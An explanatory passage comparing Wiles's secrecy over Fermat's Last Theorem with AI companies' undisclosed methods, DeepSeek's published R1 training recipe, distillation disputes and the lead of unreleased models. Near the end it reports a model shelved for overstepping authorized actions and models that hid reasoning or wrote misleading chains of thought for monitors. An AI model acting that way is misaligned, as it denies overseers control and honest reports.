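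### Why no rival arrived

Ribet told a few people about his theorem at an international congress in 1986, and large groups of mathematicians soon knew of it. Any of them could have started working on Fermat's Last Theorem when Wiles did.

Most experts thought the conjecture was out of reach. Coates did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, and Ribet says he never thought about trying. Both were speaking after Wiles had succeeded, when it was natural to stress how hard the problem had looked. But their accounts fit what Wiles recalls thinking, and mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for decades.

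Few people had the skills to prove the theorem. The Abel Prize (2016) biography calls it an amazing twist of fate that Wiles had specialized in exactly the two subjects he needed. Even with that background, he relied on Flach's paper and later on Taylor. After June 1993 everyone in the field knew the outline of his argument and the reviewers had the manuscript, yet nobody else filled the gap in the proof in more than a year. This suggests that few people could have done it, though most of those who wanted to try had never seen the details. Wiles might therefore have kept a long lead even if he had been less secretive.

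But a rival could take a different route. In early 1988, about eighteen months after Wiles began, Yoichi Miyaoka of Tokyo Metropolitan University sketched a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn. Time's *Solving The Puzzle* reported that he seemed to have "broken the code". His argument used geometry and did not depend on proving the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. The excitement lasted a few weeks. Science News' *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1988) called it a promising approach on 19 March, but by 9 April the magazine was reporting doubts. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Not Proved* reported that experts had found the proof lacking but thought the approach might still work.

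If Miyaoka's proof had been correct, Wiles would have lost the chance to be the first to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, though he would still have had an important conjecture to work on. Secrecy could not protect him from this, because Miyaoka did not need his results.

### A secret attempt and a secret result

A secret attempt is work towards a result that the worker does not yet have. A secret result is one that he has and withholds. Wiles's seven years were almost entirely a secret attempt:

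| Period | What Wiles had | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 1986 to late May 1993 | Partial results | Nearly 7 years |
| Late May to 23 June 1993 | What he thought was a proof | About a month |
| 23 June 1993 to 19 September 1994 | A public claim with a gap in the argument | About 15 months |
| 19 September to October 1994 | A proof | About a month |

In 1990 Wiles had no proof for anyone to steal, and both times he believed he had one, he announced it within weeks. His case shows that one person can hide an attempt for years, even in a field where people normally share their ideas, but it is poor evidence of how long anyone could, or would want to, keep a finished proof secret.

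Wiles had one of his partial results, a counting method, by about 1989, and apparently nobody else found it before he lectured on it in 1993. This gave him a lead of about four years. After the lectures, nobody could tell how much longer someone else would have taken to find it independently.

### Whether secrecy hurt the proof

An obvious criticism of Wiles's secrecy is that it let the error survive. Ribet said mathematicians usually give seminars, exchange e-mails and ask for feedback, and he thought it "psychologically very odd" to cut oneself off from all that. The graduate course was a weak check because Wiles had hidden its purpose, and everyone except Katz stopped attending as a result. Katz later said they had completely missed the error during those lectures. By contrast, Miyaoka presented his argument openly, and experts found it flawed within weeks.

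Katz found the problem with Wiles's proof during a confidential review, once he had a full manuscript and two months to study it. Wiles could have arranged a similar review before he went to Cambridge, giving a few experts more time with the work without making it public.

The usual defence of Wiles's secrecy is that publicity would have brought competitors. This is not very convincing for 1986, when experts knew about Ribet's theorem and still left the conjecture alone. It is much stronger for 1991 or later, because anyone who saw the counting method would have realized a proof might be possible. By the winter of 1993, others clearly wanted to finish the proof.

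Wiles also disliked working in public. He said he had loved the first seven years but had no wish to repeat the "rather over-exposed" way he worked after the gap appeared. If he had released the manuscript that winter, someone might have repaired the proof sooner, but they would have had to see the value of the Iwasawa approach, which Wiles had tried alone and abandoned in 1991.

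## OpenAI's undisclosed reasoning method and DeepSeek's published one

Wiles worked in private but published his whole proof once he had it. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, released its language model o1-preview to the public in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results.

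o1-preview was a reasoning model, which means that OpenAI had trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answered. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Older language models could also work step by step if the user asked them to, and they did better on hard problems when they did. OpenAI had found a way to train a model so that longer chains led to better answers.

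### From the first press reports to *Nature*

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Reuters reports that OpenAI staff have told the board about a possible breakthrough called Q* |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and hides its chain of thought |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes a paper on its model R1 and releases the parameters |
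| 17 September 2025 | *Nature* publishes a peer-reviewed version of the paper |

Unnamed sources told Reuters that Q* could solve school mathematics problems, but Reuters could not verify this. Later press reports linked Q* to the work behind o1, so some form of the method probably existed inside OpenAI well before o1's release.

The 130 days measure how long the method stayed unpublished after everyone could see what it did. They don't measure the time between the two discoveries, because OpenAI had its method for an unknown time before September 2024, and DeepSeek had its own for a shorter, also unknown, time before it published.

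The lag is only 46 days if measured from 5 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, the model DeepSeek compared with R1. But OpenAI had already reported test scores for the full o1 in September, so the longer figure is fairer.

### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI said it had trained the model's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and earns rewards for good results. It also published charts showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the computing power spent on training and with the computing power used while answering.

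The announcement included several complete chains of thought, in which the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. Users of the product saw only a summary. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full chains.

OpenAI did not say which problems it had trained on, how it had calculated the rewards or what algorithm it had used. A rival had to work out, for example, whether to reward each correct step or only a correct final answer. OpenAI's earlier research suggested rewarding steps. DeepSeek tried that and a branching search like those game-playing programs use, and its January paper lists both as unsuccessful.

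### How DeepSeek trained its models

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They made the first, R1-Zero, almost entirely by reinforcement learning. They started from V3-Base, a large language model that DeepSeek had trained on web pages and e-books, and repeated these steps:

1. Give the model a question whose answer a program can check, such as a competition problem in mathematics or programming.
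2. Have it write 16 separate answers, each with its own chain of thought.
3. Score each answer by a fixed rule. In mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known one. In programming, it runs the code on test cases. A correctly laid-out answer also earns a reward for its format.
4. Compare each answer's score with the rest of its group.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the better answers and less likely to write the worse ones.

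The fourth step gives each answer a number called its advantage. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210, and writes four answers. All four have the right format, so the format reward cancels out and only correctness matters.

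| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 220 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the last column. Training then makes every part of the first answer more likely, including its chain of thought, and every part of the others less likely. A rare success changes the model more than a common one. If three of the four answers had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

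The algorithm, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimization, also limits how much one round of training can change the model. An older, widely used algorithm needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. DeepSeek used the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing.

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method needs a starting model that already solves hard problems occasionally, as V3-Base did, so a company that knew the method but had a weak base model could not have made R1.

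During training, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, often where the model went back to check a step. Guo and colleagues had not given it examples of checking. Kambhampati warns against reading too much into this, because the reward depends on the final answer and reinforces useful steps and dead ends equally. He argues that the chain need not show how the model reached its answer.

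R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand readable chains of thought. DeepSeek then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on chosen examples, and added a reward for keeping to one language.

### Test scores and cost

The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. DeepSeek reported a higher score for R1-Zero in the *Nature* version than in January:

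| | January 2025 | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base at the start of training | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero, single answer | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| R1-Zero, most common of many answers | 86.7% (64 answers) | 86.7% (16 answers) |
| R1, single answer | 79.8% | 79.8% |

Nature Asia's summary of the published article gives the same 77.9% and 79.8%. The later version describes a jump in accuracy after step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which may explain R1-Zero's higher score. In January DeepSeek reported a score of 79.2% for the full o1, effectively level with R1 on a test of 30 problems.

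Kambhampati objects that a fixed set of problems can't show whether a model is reasoning or recalling answers from its training data. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of general reasoning. It matters less for the comparison with o1, because OpenAI's training data could have included the same answers.

DeepSeek first stated the cost of training in the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The training used 147,000 hours of processor time, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for preparing examples.

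The figure leaves out salaries, the earlier experiments on smaller models, and V3-Base, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But it shows how little it cost to turn a strong language model into a reasoning model once DeepSeek knew how. The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours, so running the final method took less than twelve of the 130 days.

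### How much it helped to know that it worked

Alibaba previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, soon after o1-preview, and Google previewed one in December. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Moonshot's paper also described a fairly simple method, and neither company could have copied the other's paper.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by a research institute that tracks AI development, compares this pattern to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has done something, the others know it is possible and work on it. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, with a program that scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold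 2 scored about 90%.

The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the o1 method within about two weeks of the announcement. It calls the rumour believable but gives no evidence beyond word of mouth. If the rumour is true, OpenAI's lead in the method was much shorter than the release dates suggest, because Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025.

OpenAI's hint can't explain everything, because DeepSeek had published its group-based algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had already used it to train a model on mathematics. DeepSeek did not yet have a base model as strong as V3, which it released only that December. Merton would have recognized the situation, since the necessary tools had accumulated and many capable people were working on the problem.

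Still, the hint probably helped rivals a good deal. R1-Zero improved over thousands of training steps, and a team that did not know whether the approach would work might have stopped early or used its computing power for something else. OpenAI's charts gave rivals a reason to continue. Nobody can say how many months this saved them, because after September 2024 no one could discover independently that such a model was possible.

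### The dispute over distillation

On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and said that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Gauss had answered János Bolyai in much the same way. Outsiders could check even less of Chen's claim than of Gauss's, because OpenAI had published no account of its method. The o1 models proved that OpenAI had a working method, but not that it resembled DeepSeek's.

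The next day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid for competing products. OpenAI did not publish the evidence.

DeepSeek's own results show why a developer would worry. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, most of them chains of thought. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, so copying a stronger model worked much better for a small model than trial and error.

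When *Nature*'s referees asked about the accusation, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. In the published supplement, they add that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They accept that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

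DeepSeek later explained where R1's first chains of thought came from, which its January paper had left rather vague. R1-Zero wrote them, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format. People and other DeepSeek models then rewrote those in a more natural style.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure of it. Outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek has not published its training data. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method probably did not need OpenAI's outputs.

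Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University made one such attempt in March 2025. They applied a modified version of DeepSeek's algorithm to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 50% on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek's 47% with the same base model. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 one week after o1-preview, too soon to have trained it on o1's answers. Its training data from the web could still have included text from older OpenAI models.

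The evidence suggests that DeepSeek did not copy o1's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, so a rival could not simply collect them, and others got strong results from reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's older models may still have helped a little, because the method depends on a base model that guesses well, and V3-Base's training data included some of their answers.

In a later dispute over newer models, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models. The MiniMax estimate relies on Anthropic's allegation and has no bearing on how DeepSeek trained R1.

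### What OpenAI showed after R1

R1 displayed its whole chain of thought, and OpenAI soon showed more of its own models' reasoning. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to show users a more detailed version and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. A week later, OpenAI began showing fuller accounts of the reasoning of its new model, o3-mini. These were still rewritten summaries, so they were less useful for copying the model.

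In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, whose complete chains of thought anyone can read, but it did not publish a training recipe like DeepSeek's. Competition made OpenAI open up its products somewhat, but did not force it to disclose its method the way a rival forced Darwin to publish his theory.

OpenAI is known for the first reasoning model, and DeepSeek for publishing a method that other researchers could use. Sun said in September 2025 that R1 might in some way have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Legendre had a similar advantage over Gauss because he published least squares first.

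### How far open-weight models trail

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters for free. Epoch AI has used an index that combines many tests to measure how far such models trail the best models of any kind. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

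Many of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the difference between three months and seven looks odd. It is probably partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the strongest open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI described the open-weight lag as roughly constant.

These lags reflect more than how long a secret took to spread, because a company may know exactly how a rival trained a model and still lack the computing power to match it. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative. The essay concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up by copying methods, since the leaders can copy from them too. Distillation might shrink the gap severalfold but would not close it.

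### Secret technique and computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a leading company's advantage comes from each source. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on a broad multiple-choice test and an estimate of the computing used to train it. They then split the differences in score into four parts:

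- the amount of computing
- progress shared by the whole field, measured by release date
- an advantage specific to the company, which they call its secret sauce
- whatever was left over, which they attribute to the individual model

They worked with the log-odds of a score, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On average, ten times as much computing raised the log-odds by 0.79. The best model at the end of the period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had used roughly 5,000 times as much computing as the best one at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is 3.7 factors of ten, and 3.7 × 0.79 is about 2.9:

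| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Company's secret technique | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 80–90% of performance among the most capable models. Secret techniques matter more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others to reach the same score. Differences between companies explain about 14% of the variation in scores across the whole sample, and as much as 34% in some groups of major developers.

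Their estimates for single companies are much less certain. They estimate that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as a small developer and DeepSeek 2.3 times, but the margin of error for OpenAI is so wide that it may have had no advantage. OpenAI does not publish how much computing it uses, so the conclusion about the most capable models depends heavily on an outsider's estimate of the computing used for GPT-4.5.

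The study provides little evidence about o1 itself, because Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the computing such models use while answering. When they put the ten back in, computing power was still the largest factor among the top models, but its share fell, as one would expect if the reasoning method was an unusually valuable secret.

Their approach also tends to miss secrets that rivals copy quickly. It gives each company one fixed advantage for the full two and a half years and divides shared progress into periods of about nine months. If a company finds a method and its rivals have it four months later, most of the benefit will show up as progress by the whole field.

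## How far unreleased AI models are ahead of released ones

OpenAI had the method behind o1 for months before the public could try it. During that time outsiders had only rumours to go on, as they did with Newton's manuscripts. People who ask how far such unreleased models are ahead may mean any of these:

- the number of months between the end of a model's training and its release
- the difference in ability, on a single date, between the best unreleased model and the best released one
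- how much earlier a company's employees learn something than outsiders do

An unreleased model can be far ahead by one measure and not by another. A company might spend a year testing a model that is only slightly better than its current product. It might also announce a remarkable model on the day training ends and never release it, so outsiders would know about it at once but could not use it.

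### From the end of training to release

The best-known figures come from Buck's post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after finishing its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Buck estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months.

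The seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of pretraining, when OpenAI still had to turn the model into a usable product and test it, so for part of that time it had nothing finished to withhold. The ten months for o1 start with the November 2023 press reports about Q*, its forerunner. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, so the finished o1 was probably well under ten months old when it came out.

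Buck argues that competition has since shortened the wait. OpenAI was able to hold GPT-4 back for seven months, but its lead has shrunk and it probably could not do that with a leading model today. The release of GPT-5.2 fits his argument. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that Altman then paused less important projects and OpenAI hurried GPT-5.2 out in December. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it would have waited without Gemini 3.

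The argument works only while rivals are close. If one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its models were speeding up its research, Buck expects it would feel less pressure to release them. It could then sell one model to the public and keep a much better one for its staff.

### How much earlier insiders know

Buck also tried to quantify what employees know. He estimated that a job at a leading AI company would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would learn as an outsider over the next 2.5 months.

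This is Buck's guess, though it was close to the median view of the company staff he asked. He would like someone to do a proper survey. He has friends at several companies and hears a lot of gossip, so most outsiders are further behind than he is. He counted only information that would help him make AI safer. He thinks the most valuable secrets concern how companies train their models to behave, and that technical advances in algorithms have mattered least.

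The number is small partly because an employee learns the secrets of only one company and has to wait for news of the others. Companies also reveal some abilities early. Anthropic published test results for its model Mythos a month after it began using the model internally, even though it had no plans to release it at the time. Insiders can also misjudge their own company's lead. Buck has heard that OpenAI mistakenly assumed its rivals already knew the training method behind o1. If so, OpenAI had a private lead without realizing it.

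Buck wrote the post before Anthropic had released any version of Mythos, and so before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. His figure may have been right then and too low by November. He also warns that two months will bring much more news if progress speeds up.

### Ability on the same date

To measure the difference in ability, someone would have to give a released and an unreleased model the same tasks. Outsiders can't test the unreleased one, so they mostly rely on what companies decide to show them.

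In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that OpenAI had no plans to release the model in the coming months, and that the forthcoming GPT-5 was a separate model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cited this as an example of a growing pattern in which companies keep systems considerably better than anything the public can use. It argued that hidden models would be the first to develop dangerous skills, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, and that governments and auditors could not see these models.

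One model's success in mathematics does not show that unreleased models are ahead of released ones in general. The Decoder, citing a leak to The Information, reported that as late as June 2025 OpenAI had no model in development that it considered good enough to call GPT-5. OpenAI's unreleased models seem to have been well ahead of its released ones in competition mathematics that summer, but not far ahead in much else.

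A model can also get worse before it is released. OpenAI's o3 reportedly lost some of its ability when the company adapted it for chat, and the released version did worse on a difficult puzzle test than the internal one, so part of the gap between internal and public ability remained after the release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published several mathematical results in 2026 from models it had not released. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model in February on all ten First Proof questions, research problems whose answers the organizers had encrypted. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next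 model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* attributes those ten results to an internal version of Astra and puts the computing cost at roughly $2,000. About a month later, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

By then OpenAI had a stronger model. In September it announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), attributes the manuscripts to "an internal frontier model".

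OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model solved roughly one in eleven. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that some of the most striking results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure.

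According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have proofs that are also written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The day after publishing the proofs, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. That is a modest number of corrections for so large a collection, but mathematicians had hardly begun to read it.

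Outsiders also can't tell how much help the model had. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advises readers in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

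Even if every proof is correct, the manuscripts don't measure the difference between this model and a released one. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same 4,000 problems and publish the score. Released models can solve open problems too. Meta said the same autumn that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark, through the ordinary chat window, to help write six papers that solved five open problems. Still, the number and range of OpenAI's results make a large lead in mathematics likely.

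### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Clay Institute's problems. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and it is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, it guarantees a limit on the formula's error, even for numbers too large to check by counting.

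Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his website. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him as saying he had tried to produce a written version and stopped after more than 250,000 pages.

A computer can confirm that each line of a proof written as code follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians still have to check that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't depend on a hidden assumption. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that an independent computer check was still running on the day of the announcement. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he would very probably accept the code if it passed the computer check, but that he did not yet understand the proof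 (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

Mathematicians had good reason to expect the proof to hold, but they had not yet accepted it. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two more years, and general acceptance before it considers a prize.

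Anthropic issued no statement on the day and did not respond to the Associated Press, and Alpöge's note did not say which version of Claude he had used. Four days later, the news site Axios reported that it was an unreleased research version. The report is plausible, since Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, though it did not then expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

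These cases set lower limits on the time before release:

| Model | First published result | Status on 24 November 2026 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Released in early September | At least a month |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Unreleased | More than two months |
| Research version of Claude | August 2026 | Unreleased | About three months or more, if Alpöge used the same model |

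The true waits are longer, because each company had its model for some time before it published anything the model had done.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that staff want to hold back

Some models are never released. At the end of September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

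OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra, and compares the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. This is consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra never having reached the public, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the shelved model or a different one. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that OpenAI strengthened its monitoring for unauthorized actions, the kind of behaviour that had stopped the earlier release.

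On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Researchers said that the strongest models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading chain of thought for the people monitoring them.

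Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, and named none of them. Employees who discuss secret models have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models, how many people "many employees" means, or how large a difference "far more powerful" describes.

Neither company disputed in its reply that such models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

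METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had made Anthropic's point in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before release is too late for some dangers. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals while its developers are still training it or using it themselves. METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before they let their staff use a model widely. A prominent example by November 2026 was that summer's attack on Hugging Face, which Mills attributes to unreleased models.

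### What Pachocki disclosed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his essay, gives scores for the company's models on a test that it had used privately for years. The test measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

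L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Suppose a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so L = −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki's scores are for OpenAI's own computer code. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms:

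| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that "groundbreaking results" began with the model that scored 0.76. He does not name it, but the description fits the model behind the October manuscripts. In a footnote, he says the scores improved much faster in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems that automate the work.

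The essay's chart also puts released and unreleased models on one scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary in his AI newsletter, Zvi points out a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The chart is about as close as OpenAI has come to publishing how far its unreleased models are ahead of its released ones.

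The gap is hard to translate into a difference in ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score, even though GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later and can do far more. Most of the progress between them came from reasoning and other training after the first phase, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Zvi doubts that Ord is right but accepts that he could be.

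Pachocki says he published the scores so that companies could agree on a score that nobody will go beyond until researchers can better understand and monitor what the models do. He acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* confirms that companies normally guard such figures as trade secrets. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted attention and a chance to set the standard for everyone else. That may be so, but OpenAI still gave its competitors useful information. Pachocki's proposal is weaker than it could be because, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, he set no first limit or date.

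Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test, soon published a score of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base model. OpenAI had published such scores before any rival did.

### Whether rivals forced the disclosures

The Navier–Stokes result is the nearest of these disclosures to Darwin's, though the resemblance is not close. Darwin already had his theory when a rival's paper led him to publish it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI said it took on the problem after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. It reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. Alpöge had been working on the same problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who said OpenAI's answer followed their approach. Some critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had typed into its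 products. OpenAI strongly denies this.

When OpenAI heard the rumour about its rivals, it had an unreleased model but no finished proof to disclose, and the rumour gave it a reason to show what the model could do. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, warned that mathematicians may now stop sharing promising ideas because a rumour is enough to set off such an effort. Merton described the same fear of being forestalled, but here the competitor can catch up much faster.

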